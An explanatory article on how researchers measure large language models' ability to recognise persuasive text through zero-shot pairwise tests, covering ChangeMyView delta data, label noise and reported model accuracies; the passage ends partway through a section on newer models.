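# Measuring the persuasiveness of large language models: zero-shot pairwise judgement tasks and what they show

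## What is a zero-shot pairwise persuasion test?

A zero-shot pairwise persuasion test measures how well a large language model can tell persuasive writing from unpersuasive writing. A researcher shows the model two texts, one that changed a reader's mind and one that did not, and asks which is more persuasive. The model gets no worked examples or training for the task. The researcher repeats this over hundreds of pairs, and the model's score is the share it gets right.

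Before large language models came to dominate the field, computational linguists trained programs on labelled examples to predict which arguments persuade people. Persuasion is now also a safety concern. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names harmful manipulation as a risk that providers of the most capable models commit to assessing. A pairwise test is one of the cheaper measurements available for such an assessment.

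### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is an intentional attempt to change someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour through communication, though scholars disagree about the details. The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe's widely used definition, which Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) take up in their survey *Must Read*, also requires that the attempt succeed and that the target remain free to choose. Half the texts in this test are, by design, ones that failed to persuade, so it is simpler to drop the success condition and count them as unsuccessful persuasion.

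Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, treat persuasion as one form of influence. Unlike coercion, another form of influence, persuasion works through the other person's own thinking, and that person can in principle resist it. They divide persuasion by how open it is. Rational persuasion openly offers reasons and evidence, while manipulation covertly exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. Deception is the form of manipulation that plants false beliefs. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) makes a similar distinction, defining manipulation as the harmful part of persuasion, which bypasses the target's capacity to reason.

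Some writers use "persuasion" only for honest influence. Jones and Bergen use it for dishonest influence too, partly because a person or model told to change an opinion will probably mix the two, and partly because the line between them is unclear. A writer who cites only true facts but picks them to suit the case, for example, doesn't fit clearly into either category. The broad meaning also applies in pairwise tests, so if a reply won its reader over with a made-up statistic, that reply is still the correct answer.

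The word "intentional" is hard to apply to text written by a machine, since philosophers dispute whether language models have intentions at all. Jones and Bergen suggest looking at mechanisms instead. A model may produce persuasive text because its training data contained such text, because its developers rewarded it for persuading, or because a user told it to. The problem mostly goes away in a test that uses old forum posts, because the replies were written by people who meant to change someone's mind.

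### What "zero-shot" means

A large language model is a program that has learned from hundreds of billions of words or more to predict patterns in how people use language. It generates text in response to a prompt, which is the input a user gives it. To test a model on many pairs of texts, researchers write a prompt template with fixed wording and blanks, and a script fills the blanks with each new pair.

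A prompt can also contain solved examples, which *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) calls exemplars, or "shots". A three-shot persuasion test would put three pairs before the question, each with the winner marked. A zero-shot test includes no solved examples, so the model has only the instruction to go on.

This keeps the model from picking up the habits of one data set during the test. Learning those habits can make a large difference. Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, asked models to predict where voters on a debate site stood on abortion, gay marriage and capital punishment, given the voters' traits. A conventional classifier trained on those same kinds of voters clearly beat every zero-shot language model. It had learned how opinions ran on that site, whereas the language models had to rely on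 their earlier training. However, "zero-shot" describes only the prompt, so the texts may still have been in the model's original training data.

### One item, step by step

The item below is invented, but it follows the form of the tests in *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026). Those tests used pairs from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to a reply that changes it.

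Suppose someone posts: "Cities should stop funding public libraries. Everything in them is online now, and nobody I know has borrowed a book in years."

One user replies: "Libraries are a cornerstone of civilisation and it's sad that people take them for granted. A city without one has no soul. Go and visit yours before you write it off."

Another replies: "I work in one. Most of my weekday regulars have no internet at home, and they come in to fill out job applications and benefit forms. When those forms went online, we got busier."

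The poster gives the second user a delta and ignores the first. That is the recorded outcome, and the model does not see it.

The researcher's script now inserts the replies into the template as Message 1 and Message 2. In the version by Labruna and colleagues, the instruction casts the model as a "Persuasion Detector". It defines the more persuasive message as the one with more potential to change someone's opinion, and it allows only two answers, "Message 1" or "Message 2". If the model outputs "Message 2", the script finds that this matches the record and counts one correct answer. It would have counted "Message 1" as an error, even if many other readers would have preferred the line about the city's soul. A confident answer counts the same as a hesitant one. Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of pairs, which is 807 in the test portion of the data that Labruna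 and colleagues used.

Designs differ on whether the model also sees the original post. The direct-comparison prompt of Labruna and colleagues contains only the two messages. In the library example, omitting the post would hide useful context, because the librarian's reply is strong where it turns the poster's own point, that everything is online, into a reason to keep libraries open.

Models do not always follow the required answer format. When Rescala and colleagues asked for a one-word answer on who had argued better, Llama 2 never complied. The team instead took the first permitted word in its response, which recovered an answer in about 95% of cases. Labruna and colleagues reworded the input and tried again, up to fifty times per item.

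### Why guessing scores 50%

Each item has two possible answers, one of them correct, so random guessing scores 50% on average. A model that always outputs "Message 1" also scores 50% if the researcher has shuffled the messages so that the correct one comes first in half the items. If the correct one always came first, the same model would score 100%. Shuffling is necessary because models tend to favour one position.

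The useful range of the scale runs from 50% to 100%, so a model that scores 60% is a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect result. Chance accuracy depends on the number of options. Rescala and colleagues allowed "Pro", "Con" and "Tie", so guessing would score 33.3%. An accuracy of 45% would be above chance in their set-up but below chance in a pairwise test.

### Why researchers use pairs

People are bad at judging whether a single text persuaded anyone, which would be the more obvious task to give the model. *What Changed Your Mind* (2020), an earlier study of online argument, framed its task as a comparison because human yes-or-no judgements of persuasiveness had been close to random guessing.

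Some language models also accept arguments far more readily than others. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, gave eight models single replies from ChangeMyView and asked for a yes or a no. For Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 37.6% of all judgements were a wrong yes and 8.0% a wrong no. GLM-4.7 leaned the other way, with 13.4% a wrong yes and 30.9% a wrong no. Their total error rates were almost the same, but a user would get quite different impressions of them. A pairwise judgement, in which the model chooses the more persuasive of two texts, removes the effect of this leniency from the score because every answer accepts one text and rejects the other. It doesn't, however, show whether either text was any good, since a model can correctly pick the better of two weak arguments.

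In independent scoring, the model rates each text alone, say from 1 to 10, and the researcher then compares the two ratings. This avoids any effect of order within the prompt, but it produces ties, so the researcher needs a rule for breaking them. Labruna and colleagues had a model rephrase tied messages and rescored them until one scored higher.

Researchers also put the same question to a model when they use it as an LLM judge, which is a language model that rates or compares texts in place of people. In a pairwise test, researchers check the model's answer against a recorded outcome. When an LLM judge compares two newly written arguments, there is usually no recorded outcome, so researchers use its answer as the measurement. The two prompts may be nearly identical, so readers may need to check whether a reported figure measures the model's accuracy or the arguments' persuasiveness.

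### Four abilities that are easy to confuse

Bozdag and colleagues sort research on AI and persuasion by whether the AI acts as persuader, persuadee or judge. Writing a single persuasive text and persuading someone in conversation differ enough to count separately, so there are four abilities in total.

Recognising which text persuaded people is the judge's part, and the library item is an example of it.

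Being persuaded by a text is different from judging whether it persuades someone else. Chen and colleagues gave models the same replies under two instructions. In one, the model played the original poster and reported whether the reply had changed "its own" view. In the other, it predicted as an outside observer whether the poster had changed their mind. All eight models were harder to convince as observers than in role-play. The switch should have made little difference if both instructions tested the same ability. Other researchers use the role-playing set-up to replace a human audience with a simulated persuadee, a language model that plays the person to be persuaded.

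In 2024, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic tested how persuasively models write arguments from scratch. They asked people how much they agreed with a claim before and after reading a model's argument for it.

Unlike a pairwise test, persuasion in conversation involves a live person who can object, lose interest or raise something unexpected. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied it in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In their first experiment, people in the UK rated a policy stance from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the stance again. The AI systems shifted opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did. In a second experiment, the researchers limited the AI to human message length and typing speed, and its lead over debaters who had since received coaching disappeared.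 Much of the advantage seems to have come from the amount of information the AI could deliver, which a model doesn't need to do when it gives a two-word answer about two old forum replies.

A pairwise test directly observes recognition and none of the other three.

### Why use such tests at all

Human experiments are the more natural way to study persuasion, but doing them well takes a lot of work and money. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, collected 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people across four experiments. They paid the debaters £30 an hour to prepare, with prizes of up to £1,000. Before the first experiment, they ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers to find the most persuasive ones. The results of such experiments apply only to the models tested, and new models arrive every few weeks.

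A pairwise test needs a file of old texts with known outcomes, a script and access to a model. Another team can run the same pairs on a later model and compare the scores directly. Automated methods generally share this advantage, and the review *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation* covers 30 of them from 27 papers. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine automated methods on the same fifteen models, a comparison that would be very hard to arrange with human participants.

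Testing persuasion on volunteers also raises an ethical problem, because a researcher who wants to know whether a model can talk people into a scam or a false medical belief has to try it on them. Bozdag and colleagues list this among their reasons for wanting automated evaluation, alongside cost and the variety of human audiences. A pairwise test exposes nobody to new persuasion because it uses records of past attempts. It can therefore cover only those harmful topics for which someone has recorded who was persuaded.

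Rescala and colleagues built their study on this contrast. They reason that measuring how well models generate persuasive arguments requires new human experiments as the models change, and that researchers can hardly repeat those experiments for every prompt and setting. Measuring how well a model detects persuasive content is quick and needs no human subjects. They therefore study detection to gain insight into persuasive capability, and they treat a model's ability to predict which arguments would convince a given kind of person as a proxy for its ability to target political messages. They also worry, more directly, that someone could use a model that recognises what persuades a particular group to find existing misinformation and push it towards that group. That risk comes from recognition itself, so it exists whether or not a good judge of persuasion is also a good persuader.

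## How is it decided which text was persuasive?

The answer key for a pairwise test comes from people. Some keys record that a reader's mind or behaviour changed, while others record which text readers thought was more persuasive. A widely used key of the first sort comes from *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016). Labruna and colleagues used its data set, also called Winning Arguments, for the tests described above.

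### How a reply earns a delta

People who post on ChangeMyView accept that they may be wrong, or want help changing their view. They must explain the view in at least 500 characters and take part in the discussion. When a reply changes their view, they award it a delta by answering with the character Δ and explaining how and why. A program called DeltaBot confirms the delta and updates a public leaderboard of successful persuaders.

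Under the forum's rule, as The Next Web (2019) quoted it, any user whose view has changed should award a delta. Tan and colleagues count only deltas from the original poster.

Deltas are rare. *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023) covers 3,051 ChangeMyView posts, whose posters gave deltas to 3,098 of the 283,751 comments, or 1.09%. A model that labelled every comment "not persuasive" would therefore be right about 99% of the time. Pairing each comment that received a delta with one that didn't removes this problem.

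### How a winning reply gets its losing partner

Tan and colleagues wanted to study how people phrase an argument more than which argument they choose, so they looked for losing replies on the same subject as the winning ones. They grouped everything one challenger wrote in a single line of discussion, starting with a direct reply to the post, into a series. For each series that won a delta, they searched the same thread for series that did not and picked the one whose opening reply had the most similar vocabulary.

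They measured this with the Jaccard similarity. It ignores very common words such as "the" and "of" and treats each reply as a set of distinct words:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The fraction is the number of words that appear in both replies divided by the number that appear in at least one. It ranges from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (the same vocabulary).

Suppose a winning reply about libraries contains the words {library, internet, home, job, forms}. One losing reply contains {library, internet, home, children}. They share three of six distinct words, so their similarity is 3/6 = 0.5. Another losing reply contains {library, city, soul, civilisation}. It shares only "library" with the winner, one of eight distinct words, so its similarity is 1/8 = 0.125. The first losing reply is more similar, so it is paired with the winner.

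The team also dropped cases in which an opening reply had fewer than 50 words, to exclude clarifying questions and other replies that weren't arguments. The librarian's reply in the earlier example would have been too short. They kept only threads with at least ten challengers and at least three unsuccessful series before the poster's last comment. The poster therefore probably saw several counterarguments, but may not have read the reply that became the loser.

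The team used 3,456 pairs from discussions between January 2013 and early May 2015 for training and held out 807 pairs from the following four months or so for testing, for a total of 4,263. Labruna and colleagues split the earlier pairs into 2,746 for training and 710 for validation. They found a validation pair in which the winning and losing messages were identical.

The matching does not control for length, because there was too little data to match on both length and topic. Winning replies tend to be longer, so a judge can do better than chance just by picking the longer reply.

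### How well the 2016 classifiers did

Tan and colleagues trained logistic regression models, which add up weighted features of a text to predict an outcome, and tested them once on the held-out pairs. Using only the opening replies, a model based on the number of words was 60% accurate, and one based on the replies' vocabulary was 59.6% accurate. A model based on the overlap in wording between a reply and the original post was 65.1% accurate.

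With each challenger's full series of comments, word count alone reached 66%, and the overlap features added about five points. Some of that gain may have little to do with persuasive writing. Challengers can write more when the poster keeps replying, so the length of the series partly reflects the poster's interest.

The team then cut the longer opening reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one. The accuracy of word count fell to 50%, because the replies were now equally long, while the overlap features did nearly as well as before, so the texts contained some signal beyond length. These models were trained on thousands of labelled pairs, unlike a zero-shot model, but the word-count result on the uncut replies is still a useful baseline. A language model that scores 60% on those replies does no better than a rule that picks the longer one.

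### Labels that record readers' opinions

Researchers can also ask people which text is more persuasive. Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, took short arguments from two debate sites and paired those that took the same side of the same question. Five crowd workers judged each of the 16,927 pairs. They could call one argument more convincing or the two equally convincing, and had to write a reason for their choice. They were told not to judge whether the claim was true or to express their own position. About two thirds of the workers had no standpoint on the topic.

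*Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning* (2018) describes a version of these data that keeps one worker's label per pair, and 22% of those labels (3,698) are undecided. Another version discards the ties and has 11,642 pairs, so a test on that version leaves out many of the pairs that people found hard to separate.

Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, collected arguments of 8 to 36 words for IBM and asked 15 to 17 people per pair which argument most people would have preferred for supporting or contesting the topic. The two arguments in a pair always took the same side, and their lengths differed by at most 20%. Of the 14,000 labelled pairs, the team kept the 9,100 on which at least 70% of annotators agreed.

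Toledo and colleagues also had annotators judge arguments one at a time, by asking whether they would recommend each one to a friend preparing a speech. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was only 0.1 for this question, compared with 0.42 for pairs. IBM's larger follow-up, *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019), still scores arguments singly. Researchers can later turn such scores into pairs, as Elaraby, Litman and colleagues (2024) did in *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions*, but the answer key then relies on comparisons that no annotator made directly. In Toledo and colleagues' data, the argument with the higher single score won the direct comparison in 75% of pairs.

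Each pair in Persuasive-Pairs consists of a short text and a language model's rewrite of it. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, produced 2,697 pairs by telling models to make the originals more or less persuasive. Three annotators then judged which text in each pair used more persuasive language, and whether it did so marginally, moderately or heavily. There was no neutral option, so the scale had six points. Agreement was fairly good, at 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. Pauli and colleagues state that they measure a style of writing and not whether the persuasion succeeds. Their annotators all had degrees in the arts or humanities, which suits the task of identifying rhetorical devices but makes them unrepresentative of a general audience.

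### Labels that record a change

The defunct site debate.org collected both kinds of label from the same people. Its voters said which side argued more convincingly and which side they agreed with before and after the debate. Durmus and Cardie gathered the site's debates and votes in 2018. Rescala and colleagues selected 833 of these debates, all political, and wrote a clear proposition for each, because users' titles often left it unclear what "Pro" and "Con" meant. Their test of argument quality uses the majority vote on who argued more convincingly, so it relies on opinion labels even though the data also record changes of side.

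Anthropic's dataset measures changes in agreement in smaller steps, using before-and-after ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. It has 3,939 records, according to Labruna and colleagues.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) measures a person's position on a proposition before and after a dialogue, using a finer scale from 0 to 100. The persuader argues for the proposition if the person starts at 50 or below, and against it otherwise. The score is (after − before) × s, where s is 1 if the persuader argued for the proposition and −1 if against. Someone who starts at 70 and ends at 60 therefore counts as a success of 10 points. This score is called the "persuasion delta", but unlike the forum's delta, it measures the size of the change.

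Persuasion for Good contains 1,017 online dialogues in which one person tried to persuade another to give money to charity. The label is the amount donated, so it measures behaviour, and it is the only one of these labels that costs the persuaded person anything.

| Data | Whose response | What the label records | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning Arguments (Tan and colleagues) | The original poster | A public statement that a reply changed their view | Change |
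| Debate-site pairs (Habernal and Gurevych) | Five crowd workers | Which argument is more convincing | Opinion |
| IBM pairs (Toledo and colleagues) | 15–17 annotators | Which argument most people would prefer | Opinion |
| debate.org (Rescala and colleagues) | Site users | Who argued better; side taken before and after | Both |
| Persuasive-Pairs (Pauli and colleagues) | Three annotators | Which text uses more persuasive language, and by how much | Opinion |
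| Anthropic's data | Readers of one argument | Agreement from 1 to 7, before and after | Change |
| Persuasion for Good | The person asked to donate | Amount donated | Change |

The two types of label can disagree. A reader who already agrees with an argument may call it excellent even though it can't change their mind, while another may find an argument clumsy but be persuaded by a fact they didn't know. Opinion labels also require annotators to guess about other people, most explicitly when IBM asked what "most people" would prefer. A model that predicts these labels well has learned what people regard as persuasive. That may be close to what persuades them, but the labels alone aren't enough to tell how close.

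Change labels other than the delta don't come in pairs, because each reader usually meets only one argument or one persuader. Labruna and colleagues therefore had models predict the final rating or the donation as a number. To build pairs, a researcher would have to compare shifts in different readers, and some of the difference between those shifts would come from the readers.

### How good a measure is the delta?

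The main strength of a delta is that the person whose mind was at stake awards it to the comment responsible. Some evidence also suggests that deltas are more than politeness. Petruzzellis, Bonchi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relation between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit*, followed ChangeMyView posters' activity for up to a year after their posts. Those who had awarded a delta were more likely to join or leave certain political communities on Reddit, and were roughly 20% more likely to leave the Trump supporters' forum. This is only an association, since people whose politics were already shifting may both award deltas and change forums, but it would be a surprising one if deltas were only politeness.

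One weakness of a delta is that it records only one person's verdict, which is why Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) call it idiosyncratic in *Change My View?*. In the 3,051 threads described in *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions*, people other than the poster awarded deltas to a further 776 comments. Tan and colleagues ignore such deltas, so a reply that changed a bystander's mind could still be counted as unpersuasive. Posters also award deltas in public, on a forum that celebrates open-mindedness, which may encourage some of them to be generous.

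A delta doesn't show how much the poster's view changed. Freeborn and colleagues distinguish posters who abandon their view, modify it, or concede a good point without fully changing their mind, but all three can award the same delta. They also think deltas almost certainly understate smaller shifts, because a poster may shift slightly without saying so. A pair can therefore contain one reply that earned a delta for a minor concession and another that had nearly the same effect but earned none.

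A poster may award the delta only after several exchanges, so a test that shows the model only the opening replies may leave out the words that changed the poster's mind. Chen and colleagues avoided this by rebuilding the pairs from the same forum data. They used only opening replies that had earned a delta directly and matched each with a random unsuccessful opening reply from the same thread, which gave 3,016 pairs. They acknowledge that a reply that persuaded the poster later in the conversation can now count as a failure.

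Second, if two people make the same point, the earlier one may get the delta and the later one nothing, because the reader has already changed their mind. Matching by shared vocabulary could make this more common, because it pairs the winner with the most similar loser. Tan and colleagues found that in threads with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. The effect on the pairs seems modest, though, since predicting the winner from order of entry alone was right for only 54.3% of the training pairs.

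Finally, arguments that persuade ChangeMyView users may fail on people who never asked for a debate. The forum's users choose to have their views challenged, and Chen and colleagues expect them to be disproportionately young, English-speaking and politically engaged. Petruzzellis and colleagues report that they are also much more active on Reddit than users of AskReddit, a general question forum. However, the two groups spread their political comments across communities in almost the same way, so ChangeMyView users may differ more in their willingness to argue than in their interests.

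### Why noisy labels cap the score

Suppose a hundred people who hold the same view read the same two replies, and 70 would give the delta to reply A and 30 to reply B. The data set contains the verdict of only one of them. The best possible answer is A, which has a 70% chance of matching that verdict, and reading the two texts more skilfully cannot improve those odds.

The best achievable accuracy on a whole test is the average of the larger share from each pair. If three pairs split 90–10, 70–30 and 55–45, it is (90 + 70 + 55) / 3, or about 72%. A judge can reliably exceed this only with information from outside the texts, such as the poster's history or a memory of how the thread ended.

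Noise in the labels also shrinks the differences between judges' scores. If the generally stronger reply in each pair has a 70% chance of being labelled more persuasive, a judge that always picks the stronger reply scores 70% on average. A judge that picks it in 80% of pairs scores 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. A 20-point difference in how often they pick the stronger reply becomes an 8-point difference in score.

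Collecting several votes per pair and discarding the close calls can reduce the noise in opinion data sets. When Toledo and colleagues had a new crowd relabel 500 of their filtered pairs a few months later, the share of votes for each argument correlated at 0.81 with the original share. But the filter had also removed about a third of the pairs, the ones people disagreed on most, so a high score on the remaining pairs is weak evidence of performance on close ones.

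The closest thing to an estimated cap on accuracy also comes from opinion labels. In a pilot, Habernal and Gurevych compared the choice of the most reliable worker on each pair with the label they had inferred from all the workers, and the two matched 93.5% of the time. This figure is probably too high, since the worker's own vote helped determine the label. In the debate.org data of Rescala and colleagues, where voters could also choose a tie, a single voter matched the majority only 60.69% of the time. That figure describes a typical voter, and a good judge of majority opinion could exceed it, so it isn't a cap.

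Tan and colleagues give no such estimate for their delta pairs. In a pilot they ran, people scored no better than chance, but they were judging which of two original posts came from someone open to persuasion, not which of two replies had succeeded. A direct estimate for the replies would be hard to get, because nobody can return a poster to their original view and rerun the thread, and new readers would bring their own beliefs to the question.

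A score of 65% on Winning Arguments is hard to interpret on its own, because the highest score the texts allow is unknown and 65% could be far below it or fairly close. Comparing models on the same pairs is safer because the same noise affects all of them, but the gaps between their scores probably understate the gaps in their ability to pick the stronger reply.

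## How often do models pick the text that persuaded people?

Zero-shot models usually score between 54% and 63% at picking the reply that earned the delta in pairs from the Winning Arguments dataset. Guessing would score 50%, and always picking the longer opening reply scores about 60%. Large commercial models have so far done little better than small open ones. A 2026 study found far closer agreement with deltas, but its judge could read the poster's reaction.

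### Early results

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?*, tested 13 language models on 25 social-science tasks, one of which used Winning Arguments. Each model read 434 challengers' threads, one at a time rather than in pairs, and answered whether each thread would have convinced the original poster. The researchers averaged the results over five wordings of the prompt.

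They scored the answers with macro-F1, which is harder to read than accuracy. For each label, F1 combines precision P (the share of the model's uses of that label that were right) and recall R (the share of items with that label that it found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label. Suppose half the threads earned a delta and a model always answers "no". Its F1 for "no" is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 66.7%, and its F1 for "yes" is 0, so its macro-F1 is 33.3%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

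The best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, scored 53.9%, and GPT-3.5 scored 51.7%. A smaller model that the researchers had trained on labelled threads scored 33.3%, the same as always giving one fixed answer, so it had probably learned nothing useful. GPT-4 scored only 28.6%, but this is weak evidence about how well it judges persuasion. It also scored 6.4% on a three-way empathy task where guessing gives 33.3%, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer.

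GPT-4 did much better at naming tactics. In a separate task, it sorted sentences from Reddit requests for free pizza into seven categories, such as evidence or scarcity, and scored 56.4%, compared with 52.0% for the trained model and 14.3% for guessing. A judge can identify a tactic from the text alone, but whether a text earns a delta also depends on the reader.

Labruna and colleagues later tried a pairwise method modelled on this work. They had models paraphrase each message four times, compared the paraphrases under five prompts and shuffled the order. Accuracy on all of Winning Arguments was between 50.7% and 53.7%, so they dropped the method.

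The debate.org study by Rescala and colleagues gave a more encouraging result for GPT-4, though its labels were voters' opinions. The models first judged which side had argued more convincingly in each of the 833 political debates. GPT-4 matched the majority vote 60.5% of the time, GPT-3.5 42.7% and Mistral 7B 37.7%. Llama 2 scored 24.9%, worse than random guessing among the three options. Unreadable answers were rare, so they explain little of Llama 2's low score.

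The other two tasks used 751 votes from debates on abortion, gay marriage and capital punishment. The model used a voter's traits to predict which side that person took before the debate and, in the last task, after it. Crowd workers answered the same questions.

| Accuracy (%) | Who argued better | Side taken before | Side taken after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, the best single model | 60.5 | 42.8 | 44.4 |
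| Four models combined | 61.9 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| People | 60.7 (site voters) | 39.3 (crowd workers) | 39.9 (crowd workers) |
| Guessing | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

Rescala and colleagues conclude that language models perform about as well as people. This is true of GPT-4 on all three tasks, but human performance is a low standard on the last two, where the crowd workers scored only about six points above guessing. The last task is also a poor test of judging arguments. If someone opposed abortion both before and after a debate, a model could predict their final position correctly by guessing their politics, without using the debate at all.

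The combined result comes from a logistic regression that takes the four models' answers as input. The regression learned each model's weight from labelled votes, so it isn't zero-shot. Combining helped most where the models made different mistakes. When they predicted the side taken before the debate, Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) was below 0.2 for most pairs of models, even though their accuracies were nearly the same.

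### Five models on the 807 test pairs

Labruna and colleagues report the fullest set of results on Winning Arguments. They first had four models compare the two messages directly, using the prompt described in the library example. With the messages in random order, accuracy ranged from 55.8% for Llama-3.1-8B to 60.4% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the models strongly favoured whichever message came second, so the team switched to scoring each message independently and added a fifth model, OpenAI's o3.

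In the simplest version, the model saw each message alone and rated it from 1 to 10. Other versions added the original post, a request for a brief explanation of the rating, or both. The last two rows of the table show the team's own method, which the next part describes.

| Accuracy (%) on 807 pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
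| Message alone | 56.7 | 53.8 | 56.0 | 56.1 | 55.5 |
| With the original post | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.0 | 60.8 | 59.0 |
| With an explanation | 56.3 | 60.7 | 56.4 | 59.1 | 58.2 |
| With both | 54.5 | 58.2 | 61.1 | 61.5 | 60.4 |
| Strategy scores, averaged | 60.7 | 62.8 | 60.7 | 61.8 | 60.6 |
| Strategy scores, trained classifier | 61.3 | 63.7 | 63.1 | 62.7 | 64.5 |

Adding the post helped all five models, by between 3 and 6 percentage points, where one point is about eight pairs. This fits the idea that a good reply answers the poster's own reasons, as the librarian's did.

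Asking for an explanation improved accuracy less reliably. It added 7 points for Gemma and about 3 for Gemini 2.0 and o3, but made almost no difference for the other two models. Llama did worse with both the post and an explanation than with neither. The explanation came after the score, so it may have been a justification for a number the model had already produced.

Model size made little difference. With the post included, o3 did slightly worse than Llama-3.1-8B, even though o3 is a reasoning model that was among OpenAI's strongest when it came out in 2025 and Llama-3.1-8B is small enough to run on a single graphics card. Most of the zero-shot results were also no better than those from always choosing the longer text.

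### Scoring a message strategy by strategy

Labruna and colleagues suspected that models would judge better if they looked for particular persuasion strategies. They took six from a scheme that earlier researchers had used to label news articles:

- **Attack on reputation:** the message targets a person, group or organisation instead of the topic.
- **Justification:** it makes a statement and supports it with an explanation or appeal.
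- **Simplification:** it reduces a problem to too few causes, consequences or choices.
- **Distraction:** it draws attention away from the main topic.
- **Call:** it urges the reader to act or think in some way instead of arguing.
- **Manipulative wording:** it uses loaded, exaggerated or confusing language to affect the reader emotionally.

In the library example, the reply that earned the delta relies mostly on justification. The one that failed uses manipulative wording ("A city without one has no soul") and ends with a call to action ("Go and visit yours").

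The method has two steps, which the model repeats for each message and each of six strategies. First, the prompt defines the strategy and supplies the post and message. The model writes an analysis of the message's strengths and weaknesses and records whether the strategy appears, with instructions to assume it doesn't if in doubt. Second, the model receives this analysis with the post and message and gives a score from 1 to 10. A script averages the six scores for each message and picks the one with the higher average. One pair therefore takes at least 24 model responses, compared with two for plain independent scoring.

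The score from the second prompt rates how persuasive the message is, not how strongly it uses the strategy. All six scores are therefore ratings of persuasiveness, each made after reasoning about a different strategy. A message full of personal attacks doesn't automatically get a high score for attack on reputation.

This method was 60.6% to 62.8% accurate. Compared with plain scoring when the models were also given the post, which is the fairest comparison, it was about 3 points more accurate for Gemma, 1 to 2 points more accurate for Llama, Gemini 2.0 and o3, and about 1 point less accurate for Gemini 1.5. The prompts contained no solved examples, but for each model the team chose the strategy prompt wording that worked best on labelled validation pairs, which could account for part of such a small gain.

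The researchers also checked whether the benefit came from longer prompts or from averaging six ratings. They wrote six long, general prompts about persuasiveness that didn't mention the strategies, and averaged the resulting scores. The strategy prompts beat this control by 3 to 5 points for three models, but by only 0.1 points, or a single pair, for Gemini 1.5. The control was also less accurate than showing each model the post and asking for a number. A long general analysis seems to have made the ratings worse, and the strategy definitions more than made up for that in three of the four models.

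In the last version, the team trained a small neural network to make the final choice. It received nine numbers for each message: the six scores, their average, their variance, and their entropy, which measures how evenly they are spread. It learned from the training pairs which combinations of these numbers tended to go with a delta. Because of this training, the version as a whole is not zero-shot, although the language model still produced the scores zero-shot.

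The trained classifier was 61.3% to 64.5% accurate. It beat the plain average for every model, but the difference was statistically significant only for o3. That model went from the lowest accuracy of the five with averaging to the highest with the classifier, so its scores evidently contained useful information that averaging lost. The best result was still slightly below the 65.1% accuracy of the word-overlap model from 2016.

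Labruna and colleagues also trained versions of the network to predict numbers in two other data sets. On Anthropic's data, where the network knew each reader's initial rating, it predicted the final rating exactly in 46% of cases after rounding, compared with 38% for o3 when asked directly. For donations in Persuasion for Good, the network's typical error was $4.63, while models asked directly were off by about $100 or more because their answers were far too high. The network's R², which compares its errors with those from always predicting the average donation, was −0.19. The negative value means that always predicting the average would have been more accurate.

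### Differences by subject

The team used software to sort the discussions into four broad subjects, which two experts then named. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Subject | Test pairs | Averaged scores (%) | Trained classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and culture | 166 | 61.4–69.9 | 63.9–68.7 |
| Religion and ethics | 174 | 58.0–64.9 | 65.5–67.8 |
| Economics and politics | 234 | 59.0–61.1 | 59.0–65.0 |
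| Gender, sexuality and minority rights | 233 | 57.1–61.4 | 57.5–64.4 |

Most models did better on the first two subjects, but o3 was an exception. Its averaged scores were least accurate on religion and ethics, and its trained classifier did almost equally well on all four subjects. The smaller groups have about 170 pairs each, so changing a handful of answers can shift a figure by several points.

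Labruna and colleagues suggest that persuasion strategies work less well on polarised subjects, where people hold firmer opinions. That is possible, but these figures measure how accurately models pick the winning reply, not how well the strategies work. Every pair contains a successful reply, whatever the subject. Lower accuracy on politics could also mean that the winning and losing replies were closer in quality, or that the delta depended more on the poster's existing beliefs, which the model can't see.

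### A newer set of models

Chen and colleagues tested eight models, including the much newer GPT-5.5, on the 3,016 pairs they had rebuilt from 2,262 posts in the same forum data. The other models were GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, MiniMax-M2.5, GLM-4.7, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and two sizes of Qwen2.5. In the main experiment, each model played the original poster and gave a separate yes-or-no verdict on each reply.

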